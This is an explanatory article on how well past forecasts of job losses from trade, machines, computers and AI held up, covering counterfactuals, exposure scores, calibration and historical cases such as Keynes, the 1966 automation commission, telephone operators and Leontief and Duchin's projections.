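# How well economists have forecast the effects of trade and automation on jobs

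## What counts as a forecast and how it can be checked

Since the 1930s, economists have tried to predict how new machines and foreign competition would affect jobs and wages. They studied factory machinery, then computers, then the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) between the United States, Canada and Mexico, which took effect in 1994. They also studied the China shock, the surge in Chinese manufactured exports from the 1990s to about 2010 and its effects on competing industries and places. Since 2023 they have been asking the same question about AI. The shared concern is displacement, the loss of a job because a machine or a foreign producer now does the work.

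Enough time has passed to compare most of the older predictions with what happened. The comparison is hard because many statements that people remember as predictions were not predictions, and because employment figures alone do not show how much of a change came from a machine or a trade agreement.

### Forecasts, conditions and exposure

A forecast is a statement about a future outcome, made before anyone knows it. A conditional forecast applies only if a stated event happens, such as a tariff cut or AI reaching a given level of capability. Most simulations of trade agreements are conditional forecasts, because the economist changes only the tariffs in a model. A recession in the meantime does not refute such a forecast, but it makes checking it much harder. A scenario is a description of one possible future, with no claim that it will happen.

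Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, used all of these in one survey. They wrote three scenarios for how capable AI might be by 2030, asked economists and others how likely each one was, and collected forecasts both with and without assuming that a given scenario comes true. Under the "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, the economists expected the share of adults in work or looking for it to fall from 62 per cent to 55 per cent by 2050. Their forecasts without assuming any scenario stayed close to historical trends, so reporting the 55 per cent without mentioning the scenario would misstate what they expect.

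Exposure is how far a shock could affect an occupation, industry or place. It is not a count of jobs lost, and it has no date. Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, described one widely used set of exposure scores in a March 2026 study. The creators of the scores started from a US database of the tasks in each occupation. They gave a task 1 if a language model alone could at least double the speed of the work, 0.5 if the model would need extra software to do so, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's score is the average across its tasks.

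Exposure measures leave out price, regulation and whether an employer wants the tool, so they "do not indicate any likelihood of adoption", as *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) puts it. They also don't show whether a worker whose tasks go faster will lose the job or get through more work. Anthropic's figures illustrate the gap between exposure and use. By the theoretical scores, language models could speed up 94 per cent of tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, while recorded use of Claude covered 33 per cent. The scores date from 2023, and *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) warns that policy research still builds on them even as they become more outdated.

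### How an exposure estimate became a job loss

Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025), in *The Iceberg Index*, estimated that existing AI tools could perform skills worth 11.7 per cent of US wages, or about $1.2 trillion. The researchers, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Oak Ridge National Laboratory and elsewhere, counted a skill as automatable if tools existed that a language model could use for the relevant tasks. They wrote that the index "does not predict job losses, adoption timelines, or net employment effects". They compared it to a map of earthquake zones, which marks places at risk without predicting when an earthquake will come. In their example, financial analysts do not disappear even though software can handle much of the document processing.

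Fortune magazine reported the study under the headline "AI can already replace nearly 12% of the U.S. workforce". The headline turned a share of the value of skills, spread over many occupations, into a share of people, and changed "can perform" to "can replace". A reader who multiplies 12 per cent by the 151 million workers in the study gets about 18 million lost jobs, a number the study does not support. The article under that headline, *MIT report* (Smith, 2025), included the caveat several paragraphs down. TechRadar's *More job cuts on the way?* also included it, although a reader could easily take the title for a forecast of layoffs. Something similar had happened to Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's 2013 estimate that 47 per cent of US jobs were at high risk of automation. As The Conversation pointed out, that estimate was a claim about technical feasibility.

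Single exposure figures are unreliable even when people read them correctly. *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk*, from the Luxembourg research institute LISER, reports that researchers got "high exposure" shares ranging from 14 to 51 per cent when they gave four leading AI models the same occupational data. Exposure scores can still be useful, because economists can check years later whether employment shrank more in high-scoring occupations than in low-scoring ones.

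### The counterfactual

Suppose a country has 100 million jobs and, because its population is growing, would have 110 million ten years later if nothing unusual happened. A surge of imports closes factories that employed 3 million people. Other businesses hire 1 million people they otherwise wouldn't have. The country ends the decade with 108 million jobs.

Suppose that employment in a country rises from 100 million to 108 million over a decade, and that it would have reached 110 million without an increase in imports. The 110 million is the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the shock, and the effect of the shock is the difference between that figure and actual employment. Here the effect is a net loss of 2 million jobs. The gross loss, which counts only the jobs that disappear, is 3 million, because 1 million jobs are created elsewhere. A forecaster who predicted a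 net loss of 2 million jobs from imports would be exactly right, even though employment rose by 8 million. If imports instead caused no net loss but a recession reduced employment to 98 million, the same forecast would be wrong, but it would look right to anyone who checked it against the change in total employment.

A raw total therefore can't confirm or refute a forecast of this kind, but officials and campaigners often use totals that way. In its fact sheet *NAFTA* (2008), the Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR) listed as a myth the claim that NAFTA had eliminated American jobs, citing a rise in US employment from 110.8 million in 1993 to 137.6 million in 2007. In *The Truth about NAFTA*, written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, Yu and Riley (2014) cited nearly 25 million net new jobs to counter the politician Ross Perot's warning of a "giant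 sucking sound" of jobs leaving the country. Perot may have been badly wrong, but a growing country adds jobs in most years with or without a trade agreement.

Opponents of trade can make the same mistake in reverse by blaming Chinese imports for every lost manufacturing job. US manufacturing employment fell by 5.8 million, from 17.2 million in 1999 to 11.4 million in 2011, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's 2014 summary of *Import Competition and the Great U.S. Employment Sag of the 2000s*. The study itself, by Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2014), puts the net loss from Chinese competition at 2.0 to 2.4 million jobs.

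Economists cannot observe a counterfactual, so they estimate it, most often by comparing workers, industries or places that a shock hit hard with others that it barely affected. When they compare places, they use local labour markets, which are areas within which people both live and work. In US studies these are counties or commuting zones, which are groups of counties linked by commuting. The method misses any harm that falls on everyone equally. Anthropic acknowledges that its own research on AI has this limit and would not attribute a rise in unemployment to AI if it happened in parallel for all workers.

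Effects also spread from one group to the other. Acemoglu and colleagues had to account for displaced workers moving into other sectors, which raises employment there, and for lost incomes reducing spending, which lowers it. The "actual" effect used to check an old forecast is therefore also an estimate, and is sometimes disputed.

### Six questions for any forecast

A forecast about jobs can be right on one point and useless on another, so it helps to take it apart.

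1. Direction: did the forecaster expect the shock to raise or lower employment or wages, compared with the counterfactual?
2. Size: by how much, and was the number gross or net?
3. Industries or occupations: which ones did the forecaster expect to shrink or grow?
4. Places: did the forecast cover regional concentration, the degree to which losses fall on a few local labour markets?
5. Speed: when would the losses come, and what did the forecaster assume about adjustment speed, meaning how quickly displaced workers find comparable work and affected places regain employment?
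6. Uncertainty: did the forecaster give a range or a probability?

Two recent predictions that Karger and colleagues quote differ in how much of this list they cover. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggested that AI could push unemployment to 10–20 per cent within five years. This gives a direction, a size and a date, but "could" leaves the probability open, and no place is specified. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, predicted that "whole classes of jobs" would disappear. This is a claim about gross losses in unnamed occupations, and it is compatible with almost any level of total employment.

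Older forecasts have the same problem. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, tried to score long-range predictions from past decades and concluded that it was hard to learn much from them, partly because so many were too vague. A statistician can check a 1987 forecast that 52.0 per cent of German women aged 15 to 64 would be registered as employed in 1990. It is harder to check a 1964 forecast that automation would advance by 2000 "from many menial robot services to sophisticated, high-IQ machines", because it is unclear how many services count as "many" or what a high-IQ machine is.

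Forecasters who left one of the six questions unanswered were not wrong about it, but a government deciding where to spend its retraining money needed the answer and could not get it from a national total, even a correct one.

### Checking the pattern and the confidence

The following invented case has three industries and a forecast whose total is perfect.

| Industry | Predicted change in jobs | Actual change in jobs |
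|---|---|---|
| Textiles | −30,000 | +10,000 |
| Furniture | −10,000 | −10,000 |
| Electronics | +10,000 | −30,000 |
| Total | −30,000 | −30,000 |

The forecaster got the total right but sent help to the wrong factories. This kind of failure can be detected with correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two sets of figures move together. At 1, industries with larger predicted gains had larger actual gains, and plotting one against the other gives a straight line. At 0, the predictions were no guide to which industries did better or worse. At −1, as in the table, the plot is also a straight line, but industries with larger predicted gains had smaller actual gains. Real forecasts can be nearly as bad. Kehoe reported in *The Challenges of Predicting the Impact of Trade Reforms* that the average correlation between predicted and actual changes in trade was about zero for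 the NAFTA models presented at a 1992 conference.

Correlation, however, does not measure whether a forecast got the size of the changes right. If every industry's actual change is ten times the predicted one, the correlation is still 1. A fair check needs to compare both the pattern and the amounts. It also needs to compare the forecast with a simple alternative, since some outcomes are easy to predict. Anthropic notes that the US government's forecasts of growth by occupation got the direction right but added little to a straight-line extension of past trends.

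Calibration is how closely a forecaster's confidence matches the results. When a well-calibrated forecaster is 80 per cent sure, the forecast comes true about 80 per cent of the time. Judging calibration requires many forecasts, because an event with a 10 per cent chance sometimes happens.

Professional economic forecasters have been poorly calibrated. The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024) describes a study of 16,559 economic forecasts made since 1968. On average, the forecasters were 53 per cent confident but were right 23 per cent of the time. When they claimed to be certain, they were right in only two cases out of three.

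Marco Del Negro, in the New York Fed's *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (2024), found that forecasters were too confident about output and inflation one to two years ahead. Their squared errors averaged two to four times what their stated uncertainty implied, so a typical miss was roughly 1.4 to 2 times as large as they allowed for. The result is firmer for output than for inflation. Less than a year ahead, the same forecasters if anything overstated their uncertainty. Trade and automation affect jobs over a decade or more, and Muehlhauser could not find a good study of forecasting accuracy that far ahead, so there is little evidence to support a narrow range around a ten-year jobs forecast.

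### Where the numbers come from

Most of the forecasts come from five kinds of method. Economists simulate tariff changes with general equilibrium trade models, which are computer models of whole economies in which prices and wages adjust until supply equals demand in every market. A jobs multiplier converts a sum of money into a number of jobs. For example, *The Benefits of Trade Liberalization*, from Business Roundtable, an association of US chief executives, credits every $1 billion of manufactured exports with 15,000 new jobs. Input-output projections use tables of what each industry buys from every other to trace how a change in demand for one product alters employment among its suppliers. Task exposure scores rate what a technology could do in each occupation. In expert surveys, researchers ask informed people for numbers and report the middle answer and the spread.

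Each method's assumptions partly determine its results. Many general equilibrium models hold total employment fixed, so they can show workers moving between industries but not a national job loss. A multiplier that counts only exports always yields a job gain because it leaves out the jobs that imports replace.

Forecasts of job losses also come from people who are not economists. "The experts predicted" often refers to an engineer, an executive, a politician or an advocate. Engineers know what a machine can do, which is closer to a measure of exposure than to a forecast of employment. Executives may know their own firms' plans, but those firms may also sell the machine. USTR was defending an agreement that its own government had signed. These people may still be right, but neither their errors nor their successes should be counted as economists'.

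The 2026 survey, run by the Forecasting Research Institute with academic partners, kept four groups separate: 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 people with a record of highly accurate forecasting, and 401 members of the public. Karger and colleagues found more disagreement within the groups than between them. Economists' opinions about AI therefore vary widely around a middle view.

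### Why remembered forecasts mislead

The forecasts that people still quote are a biased sample. Muehlhauser observed that writers list a few old predictions that look prescient if they think long-range forecasting is feasible, and a few that failed badly if they think it is hopeless. Examples of both kinds are easy to find. A forecast of small effects that turned out about right supports neither argument, so people tend to forget it.

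Correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement, because the people who make such predictions tend to make many wild ones. Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang showed this in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), and tested the idea on interest-rate and inflation forecasts in the Wall Street Journal. Sung Won Sohn was among the few economists to foresee a burst of high inflation, but according to Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*, he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the two preceding periods.

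A lone dissenter who correctly predicted a wave of factory closures may have understood something that others missed, or may have predicted disaster every year. Readers can tell which only by checking the dissenter's reasoning and other forecasts. The best safeguard is to use forecasts collected before the outcome was known, such as the papers from a single conference or a regular series of official projections, because nobody could have picked them for how they turned out.

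## Predictions of mass unemployment from machines, 1930 to 1970

The British economist David Ricardo had believed that machines benefited everyone, including workers. In 1821 he changed his mind, arguing in "On Machinery", a chapter he added to the third edition of his *Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, that they could make some workers redundant. In his example, an employer who produces food and other necessities spends £13,000 a year on wages, then moves half the workers to building a machine for a year. This halves the output of necessities, so the employer can spend only £5,500 on wages the next year, even though profit has not fallen.

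Ricardo was describing a possibility, so he gave no date and no number of jobs. He also thought that machines came into use gradually and were mostly bought with new savings, which would soften the effect. Later forecasters disagreed mainly about whether machines would take over work faster than employers found other uses for people.

### Keynes's forecasts for 2030

The British economist John Maynard Keynes (1930), in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, gave the name "technological unemployment" to unemployment that arises because people find ways of saving labour faster than they find new uses for it. Writing during a world depression, he expected his readers to hear a great deal about this problem, but he called it "only a temporary phase of maladjustment". He did not say how long the phase would last or who would be out of work.

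Keynes was more specific about the long run, predicting that by about 2030 the standard of living in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high as in 1930, which requires growth of roughly 1.4 to 2.1 per cent a year. Crafts (2021), in *The 15-Hour Week*, found that British output per person in 2011 was already a little over five times its 1931 level. For the United States, Friedman (2015), in *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance*, found output per person on course for the full eightfold increase. Keynes had assumed no important wars when he wrote that humanity might solve its "economic problem" within a century, but this growth occurred despite the Second World War.

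Keynes thought that most people would need some work to be contented, and suggested that sharing out what remained, at about three hours a day or fifteen a week, could postpone the difficulty for a long time. He clearly expected hours to fall a long way, and economists usually treat the fifteen hours as his forecast, although he stated it more loosely. According to Crafts, British men worked about 2,500 hours a year in 1931 and 1,840 in 2011, a fall of a little over a quarter. Fifteen hours a week is 780 a year, so the forecast implied a fall of about two thirds by 2030.

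The American full-time working week fell as incomes rose, from 69 hours in 1830 to 47 in 1930 and just under 39 in 1970, and then stopped falling. Friedman argues that because the halt was sudden, an explanation cannot rely too heavily on slow changes such as work becoming safer and more pleasant. His own explanation is that the typical family did not receive the income growth that Keynes foresaw. Real median family income in the United States grew by 2.8 per cent a year from 1947 to 1973, but by only 0.3 per cent a year from 1973 to 2012. At the average rate for 1947 to 2012, it would grow to only about three and a half times its starting level in a century.

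This fits the American timing well, but it can't be the whole answer, because even if the American week had kept shrinking after 1970 as it had since 1930, it would still be between 27 and 30 hours in 2030. Keynes also underestimated how much people would want to earn. Econlib quotes the Harvard economist Richard Freeman, who wrote that Keynes failed to appreciate "the power of economic incentives" to make even well-off people work long hours. When hourly pay rises, a worker can afford more time off, but each hour off also costs more in lost earnings.

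Crafts adds that people took much of their extra leisure in retirement. A 20-year-old British man could expect 4.7 years of retirement in 1931 and 16.4 years in 2011, and he had to keep working in middle age to pay for it. Over a lifetime, his expected hours of leisure and unpaid work at home rose by 58 per cent. Crafts estimates that Keynes would have predicted 53 per cent if he had considered whole lifetimes and shared the common 1930s views on life expectancy. That comparison favours Keynes because it includes unpaid work at home. Leisure alone rose by about 42 per cent, while the same assumptions imply a rise of 56 or 57 per cent.

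Keynes's error about working hours is relevant to jobs because it came from expecting people's material needs to be met, which would leave too little work to go round. Instead, people kept buying more, and employers kept hiring to supply them.

### The automation debate of the 1960s

The same worry returned in the United States after unemployment reached 6.7 per cent in 1961, just as companies were installing computers and automatic machine tools. On 22 March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum. Its 35 members included the chemist Linus Pauling, the student activist Tom Hayden and a few economists, among them Gunnar Myrdal and Robert Heilbroner. The three revolutions were in weaponry, human rights and "cybernation", the combination of computers with self-regulating machines. The committee's central claim was that cybernation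 creates "almost unlimited productive capacity which requires progressively less human labor" (reprinted in Modern Age's *To get the whole world out of bed*).

From this they concluded that jobs could no longer be the main way of distributing income, and they asked the government to guarantee everyone an adequate income as a right. They gave no date or unemployment rate, but described the change as already under way.

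Unemployment fell from an average of 5.2 per cent in 1964 to 3.5 per cent in 1969, while the number of Americans in work rose from about 69 million to 78 million. The 1964 tax cut and growing spending on the Vietnam War made demand for labour unusually strong, so the rise in employment doesn't prove that machines destroyed no jobs. But if machines had made millions of people unnecessary, as the committee claimed, higher spending would have produced more goods without bringing those people back to work.

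Many economists had expected unemployment to fall. President Kennedy's Council of Economic Advisers, under Walter Heller, blamed high unemployment on weak spending and argued that tax cuts could bring the rate down to 4 per cent. It reached that level at the end of 1965. The council had hoped for this about two years earlier, but Congress did not pass the tax cut until 1964.

### Herbert Simon

Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI who later won the Nobel prize in economics, predicted in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965) that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a person could do. He still expected full employment, because he thought machines' advantage over people would be larger in some tasks than in others, and employers would go on using people where it was smallest. He expected more people to work in personal services and rising productivity to increase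 workers' real wages. In 1966 he called automation a "bogeyman" that distracted people from real problems.

His forecast for machines was badly wrong, since no computer in 1985 could do most human jobs. His forecast for employment was right, as about 107 million Americans had jobs that year. This does not confirm his theory, because he was predicting what would happen if machines could do any job, and they could not. His forecast for wages held for less than a decade. By Friedman's figures, the average hourly wage of non-supervisory workers, in 2013 dollars, fell from $21.23 in 1973 to $20.13 in 2013.

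### The 1966 Commission

In August 1964 Congress created the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress to study the effect of technical change on jobs. Its report, *Technology and the American Economy*, appeared in February 1966. The commissioners included the economist Robert Solow, the sociologist Daniel Bell, the union leader Walter Reuther and Thomas Watson Jr., the head of IBM. They wrote that technology "eliminates jobs, not work". They agreed that the pace of technical change had increased since the Second World War, but saw no evidence that in the next ten years it would outpace the growth in demand that sensible government policy could supply.

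This was also a conditional forecast, and the late 1960s supported it. The mid-1970s fit the forecast less well, as unemployment averaged 8.5 per cent in 1975, still within its ten years. But that followed a jump in oil prices and a deep recession, and productivity growth had slowed, whereas a wave of labour-saving machines would have raised it. The commissioners predicted total employment much more accurately than "The Triple Revolution" did.

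They partly foresaw who would lose. They wrote that technical change helped determine which people, industries and places unemployment would hit, and that workers with little schooling were last in line for jobs. They recommended public employment for people who could not find work, relocation assistance, and regional development programmes. These proposals show that they did not expect strong demand to solve everything, and they were also right about that. Even in 1969, with the labour market at its tightest, unemployment was 6.4 per cent among black and other non-white workers and 3.1 per cent among white workers.

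They described who was vulnerable but did not estimate how many workers would be permanently worse off, or in which towns. They also thought the general level of demand was the main influence on how long displaced workers stayed unemployed. If so, a government that kept demand high could expect most displaced workers to recover fairly soon. Testing this would have required following individual workers for years after a machine replaced them, and economists of the time had almost no such data.

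### Telephone operators

Two economists have since assembled such data for one of the largest cases of automation in American history. In 1920 about 2 per cent of working women in the United States were telephone operators, who connected each call by plugging wires into a switchboard. The telephone company AT&T was the country's largest employer of women. In the late 1910s it began replacing operators with mechanical switches, which let callers dial numbers themselves. Its engineers had projected that the switches would cut the number of operators in large cities by up to 80 per cent.

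This projection would have looked wrong for a while, because the telephone industry employed about 135,000 operators in 1920 and 182,000 in 1930. The network was growing faster than AT&T was converting it to dial. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, avoided this problem by comparing cities. AT&T's regional companies converted exchanges one at a time. Smaller cities usually switched completely in a few minutes, but similar cities switched years apart. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, and Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, in March 1939.

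Feigenbaum and Gross took the dates from AT&T's archives and thousands of newspaper articles, and combined them with full census records from 1910 to 1940. Their main sample has about 2,850 cities with up to 100,000 people, of which 261 had switched by 1940. For each census, they compared changes in cities that had switched with changes in those that had not, allowing for different trends in larger and smaller cities. The comparison would be misleading if AT&T had chosen cities where other jobs for women were already growing quickly, but Feigenbaum and Gross found little sign of this. Local population was the best predictor of a changeover, and women's employment had followed similar trends in both groups of cities beforehand.

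After a city switched to dial telephones, the number of telephone operators among white, American-born women aged 16 to 25 fell at once by 50 to 80 per cent and did not recover. That removed nearly 2 per cent of this group's jobs in the city. Women who might later have become operators also lost opportunities, because as many as 40 per cent of operators left each year and the company had constantly hired replacements. Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that 10 to 15 per cent of the women in the most affected cohorts may have lost the chance of an entry-level job.

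#### The young women who came later

The next cohorts of young women were nevertheless about as likely to be in work as they would have been without the switch. The estimated change in their employment rate is 0.03 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 0.8 points either way. The lost operator jobs had employed only 0.66 per cent of the young women in the group, which is smaller than that margin, so on this figure alone it is still possible that nothing replaced those jobs.

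The jobs that young women took provide better evidence. Among those with jobs, the share employed as operators fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the share in restaurant work rose by 0.8 points and the share working as typists, stenographers and secretaries rose by 0.5 points. These two increases offset most of the loss. Women in their early twenties more often moved into office jobs that paid about as well as switchboard work, while those aged 16 to 20 were more likely to end up waiting tables for less money.

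Cheaper telephone service does not explain the new jobs, because AT&T generally raised its rates after a switch and dialling saved a business less than an hour and a half per telephone each year. Feigenbaum and Gross found that most of the growth in secretarial work came in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. They suggest that some employers had already wanted such workers but could not compete with the telephone company for them. They found no fall in young women's wages, though their data could not rule out a change of 10 per cent in either direction.

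#### The operators who lost their jobs

The women already working at the switchboards did worse. Historians usually lose track of women in old censuses because most changed their names when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees that amateur genealogists had posted online to follow about 27,000 operators from one census to the next. They compared each operator with working women of similar age and family circumstances in the same neighbourhood, and operators in cities that switched with those in cities that did not.

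Ten years later, women whose city had switched were 8 percentage points less likely to be operators, a reduction of about a third. Few had found other work in the telephone industry or on private switchboards. Those who had been 26 or older were about 7 points less likely to have any job. Women who still had jobs were about 10 points more likely to have moved into a lower-paying occupation. Some women, especially the older ones, had left town.

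A smaller survey by the US Women's Bureau, published in 1933, covered 78 displaced operators in two cities. A year after losing their jobs, 18 were back with the telephone company, 33 had found work in other industries, and 27 had done neither. Many of those with new jobs had been unemployed in between and now earned less.

A forecaster who predicted in 1920 that dial telephones would not reduce employment among young women would have been right, as far as anyone can tell, but would have missed nearly all of the harm to displaced operators. This is partly because each census counts a new group of 16- to 25-year-olds. A woman who lost her job at 24 and never found one as good had left the group by the next census, and a teenager who had never worked at a switchboard and became a typist instead had taken her place in the figures. The employment rate can therefore return to its old level even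 if no displaced operator has recovered.

The new jobs did not appear everywhere, either. In the cities hit hardest by the Great Depression, young women's employment fell after a switch, and it fell further where the slump was deeper. This supports the Commission's emphasis on demand. Employment also held up less well in cities that depended on manufacturing, where most jobs went to men and there was less office work to move into. Even in these cities, the telephone company had removed only a small share of jobs, whereas competition from Chinese imports would later close the main employers in some towns.

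## Predictions about computers and jobs, 1978 to 2000

When companies bought their first office computers, forecasters often predicted that the machines would displace large numbers of clerks. Riche (1982), an economist at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, pointed out that clerical work grew instead. The number of clerical workers in the United States rose from about 10 million in 1960 to more than 18 million in 1980, and their share of all employment rose from 15 to 19 per cent.

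The microprocessor, which puts a computer's central circuits on a single silicon chip, revived the prediction in the late 1970s by making computing so cheap. On 31 March 1978 the BBC broadcast Edward Goldwyn's *Now the Chips are Down*, an episode of its science series Horizon. The BBC told viewers that a chip costing less than £5 could do the work of a giant computer of a few years earlier, and that productivity gains in offices, shops and factories "will cost millions of jobs". The film covered word processors, computer-driven warehouses and an automated Fiat production line. It also presented a body scanner made by the British company EMI as an example of the industries chips could create.

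The BBC gave no date and did not say whether it meant gross or net losses. The forecast looked right for some years because British unemployment passed 3 million in the early 1980s, but this happened during a deep recession, which high interest rates and a strong pound had made worse. By 2000 about 27 million people in Britain had jobs, compared with about 25 million in 1978. Millions of individual jobs probably disappeared in those 22 years, but the lasting mass unemployment the BBC warned of did not follow.

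### The Nora-Minc report

Two senior French civil servants, Simon Nora and Alain Minc, made more specific forecasts in a report to their president the same year. The report, published in English as *The Computerization of Society* (1980), described employment as the outcome of a race between two effects. Rising productivity would reduce the need for workers, while lower costs would win new markets and increase that need. They thought the first effect was certain and quick, and the second slower and less certain.

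Since the Second World War, French service industries had absorbed most of the growing number of people looking for work. Nora and Minc expected networked computers to end this. They estimated that banks could manage with up to 30 per cent fewer staff over ten years, and insurers about the same. They also expected a "massive" effect on France's 800,000 secretaries, but said they could not quantify it.

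Nora and Minc explained that the 30 per cent measured the extra staff banks would otherwise have needed to handle growing business. A bank with 1,000 employees that would have needed 1,300 by 1988 could manage with 1,000, without dismissing anyone. French banks had been adding 5 to 10 per cent to their staff each year, so the jobs would be lost to people who might have joined later, like the young American women who never became telephone operators.

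Nora and Minc relied on surveys of large employers because they considered the available economic models inadequate, and declined to say how fast the changes would come. They wrongly expected services as a whole to stop adding jobs; French service employment kept growing in the 1980s and 1990s. Unemployment roughly doubled in the decade after their report, but the 1979 oil shock and slow growth make it hard to blame computers. They had also suggested that demand for health care, education and leisure could create jobs if the government encouraged it, and these sectors did expand.

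### How Leontief and Duchin projected jobs

Wassily Leontief, who won the 1973 Nobel prize in economics for developing input-output analysis, was more pessimistic than most economists. In *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (Leontief, 1983), he predicted that people's role in production would shrink as the role of horses in farming had before tractors replaced them. He and Faye Duchin, a colleague at New York University, then tried to calculate the effect of computers on each occupation up to 2000 in *The Future Impact of Automation on Workers* (Leontief and Duchin, 1986).

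The calculation starts with technical coefficients, which are the amounts of each input that an industry uses per dollar of output. If carmakers buy 10 cents' worth of steel for every dollar's worth of cars, the coefficient is 0.10. Steelmakers need electricity and coal in turn, so extra car sales raise output in many industries. If x is the list of all industries' outputs, A is the table of coefficients, and f is final demand, meaning what households, governments and other final buyers purchase, then:

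x = Ax + f, which gives x = (I − A)⁻¹f

Here I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. Another table lists how many workers in each of 53 occupations an industry needs per unit of output. Multiplying this table by output, x, gives the number of jobs in each occupation. Leontief and Duchin also linked investment to growth in output, so that an industry that expanded or automated had to buy equipment, which created jobs at the companies that made it. They took most of their figures for final demand from the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

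Leontief and Duchin then changed the coefficients to represent automation, using case studies and their own judgement. *Clerical Employment and Technological Change* (Hunt and Hunt, 1986) sets out their assumptions for word processors. Leontief and Duchin assumed that a word processor would save 80 per cent of the time spent typing, and that 70 per cent of typists would have one by 1990. If nobody had one at the start, this would reduce the number of typists needed for a given amount of work by 0.8 × 0.7, or 56 per cent. They also assumed that 24 per cent of secretaries typed full time and that the rest typed for a fifth of their day. The average secretary therefore spent about 39 per cent of the time typing, so word processors would reduce the need for secretaries by about 22 per cent.

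The 80 per cent saving came from the most optimistic source Leontief and Duchin cited. Another source estimated a saving of 20 per cent, which would have reduced the need for typists by only 14 per cent. As Hunt and Hunt warned, an elaborate model can appear to have produced a forecast that depended mostly on judgements, such as which estimate to use.

Leontief and Duchin ran four scenarios. The first three assumed no further automation after 1980, gradual automation and rapid automation, respectively. All three required more workers than the country was likely to have, because they allowed for no productivity growth except from computers. For the fourth, Leontief and Duchin kept the rapid automation but scaled down demand until the number of jobs matched the expected labour force. Because total employment was set this way, the scenario could not show whether computers would cause unemployment.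 Leontief and Duchin concluded that automation would not cause dramatic unemployment by 2000 if the economy moved smoothly to the new technologies, but they had not modelled how workers would make that move.

### The projections and the outcome

Hunt and Hunt tabulated the fourth scenario for 1982 to 1995. The table below compares that scenario with the Bureau's projections for 1988 to 2000 and the actual changes, which come from Alpert and Auyer (2003), *Evaluating the BLS 1988–2000 employment projections*. Because the periods and job definitions differ, the table shows the direction of the changes more reliably than their exact size.

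| Group | Leontief and Duchin, 1982–95 | Bureau projection, 1988–2000 | Actual change, 1988–2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All jobs | +34% | +15% | +22% |
| Managers | +11% | +22% | +22% |
| Clerical workers | −1% | +12% | +16% |
| Bank tellers | −18% | +5% | +6% |

Leontief and Duchin projected 143.8 million jobs in 1995. The United States reached that number in 2000, by the Bureau's count. Their error on clerical work was much larger. They expected 17.8 million clerical workers in 1995, including cashiers, or about 12 per cent of all jobs. The Bureau counted 25.6 million in 2000, or about 18 per cent, even without cashiers.

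They were right that the country would need fewer secretaries and typists, a group the Bureau had expected to grow slowly. But other office work expanded. The number of general office clerks rose from 2.5 million in 1988 to 3.2 million in 2000, and the Bureau had underestimated the number of adjusters, investigators and collectors by about 400,000.

Hunt and Hunt explained in 1986 why Leontief and Duchin's projection of clerical jobs was likely to be too low. Leontief and Duchin assumed that word processors would create no lasting extra work, but easier revision encourages more drafts and form letters. They also applied the same savings to firms of every size, although an office with one secretary cannot cut its secretarial staff by a fifth. Ayres, Brautzsch and Mori noted in *Computer Integrated Manufacturing and Employment* (1987) that the model also had no link from lower costs to lower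 prices and higher demand.

New kinds of work are even harder to represent in a table of coefficients. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, note that clerical occupations were a major source of new jobs while machines were replacing American farm workers. Hunt and Hunt saw no persuasive evidence of a significant fall in clerical jobs, and they were right until 2000. After that, the number of office and administrative jobs fell by several million.

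The American writer Jeremy Rifkin popularised the pessimistic argument in *The End of Work* (1995). He wrote that machines could replace workers in more than 90 million of 124 million American jobs. That figure measured exposure to automation, but Rifkin also forecast that new industries would not absorb displaced workers and that the economy was moving towards having almost no workers. He recommended a shorter working week and more paid community work.

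US unemployment fell from 5.6 per cent in 1995 to 4.0 per cent in 2000, and about 12 million more people had jobs. Five years is a short test of a forecast about the following century, but in 2024 employment was more than 30 million above its 1995 level. Rifkin had described the collapse as already under way, as "The Triple Revolution" had in 1964.

### How accurate were the official projections?

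The Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections are a better test of forecasting than Rifkin's, because the bureau has published them regularly for decades. Its economists first project the labour force, then the number of jobs in each industry, then each occupation's share of an industry's jobs, which they call a staffing pattern. Careers advisers and students use the projections.

In its projections for 1988 to 2000, the Bureau of Labor Statistics underestimated total employment by 7.6 million, or 5.3 per cent. Alpert and Auyer, who worked at the Bureau, found that it had correctly predicted whether employment would rise or fall in eight of nine broad occupational groups. The average error for 338 individual occupations was 23 per cent, ranging from 33 per cent for those with fewer than 50,000 workers to 15 per cent for those with 600,000 or more.

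*Evaluating BLS labor force, employment, and occupation projections for 2000* (Stekler and Thomas, 2005) gives an average error of 45 per cent for the same 338 occupations. The lower figure is more plausible, because only 22 occupations had errors of 60 per cent or more, and those errors would have to average over 400 per cent to produce the higher figure. When Stekler and Thomas gave larger occupations more weight, the average error was 15 per cent.

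The Bureau was much worse at predicting decline than growth, which these averages don't show. It had projected growth for 202 of the 232 occupations that grew, but a fall for only 32 of the 106 that shrank. Students who used the projections to avoid shrinking occupations would have had no warning about the other 74.

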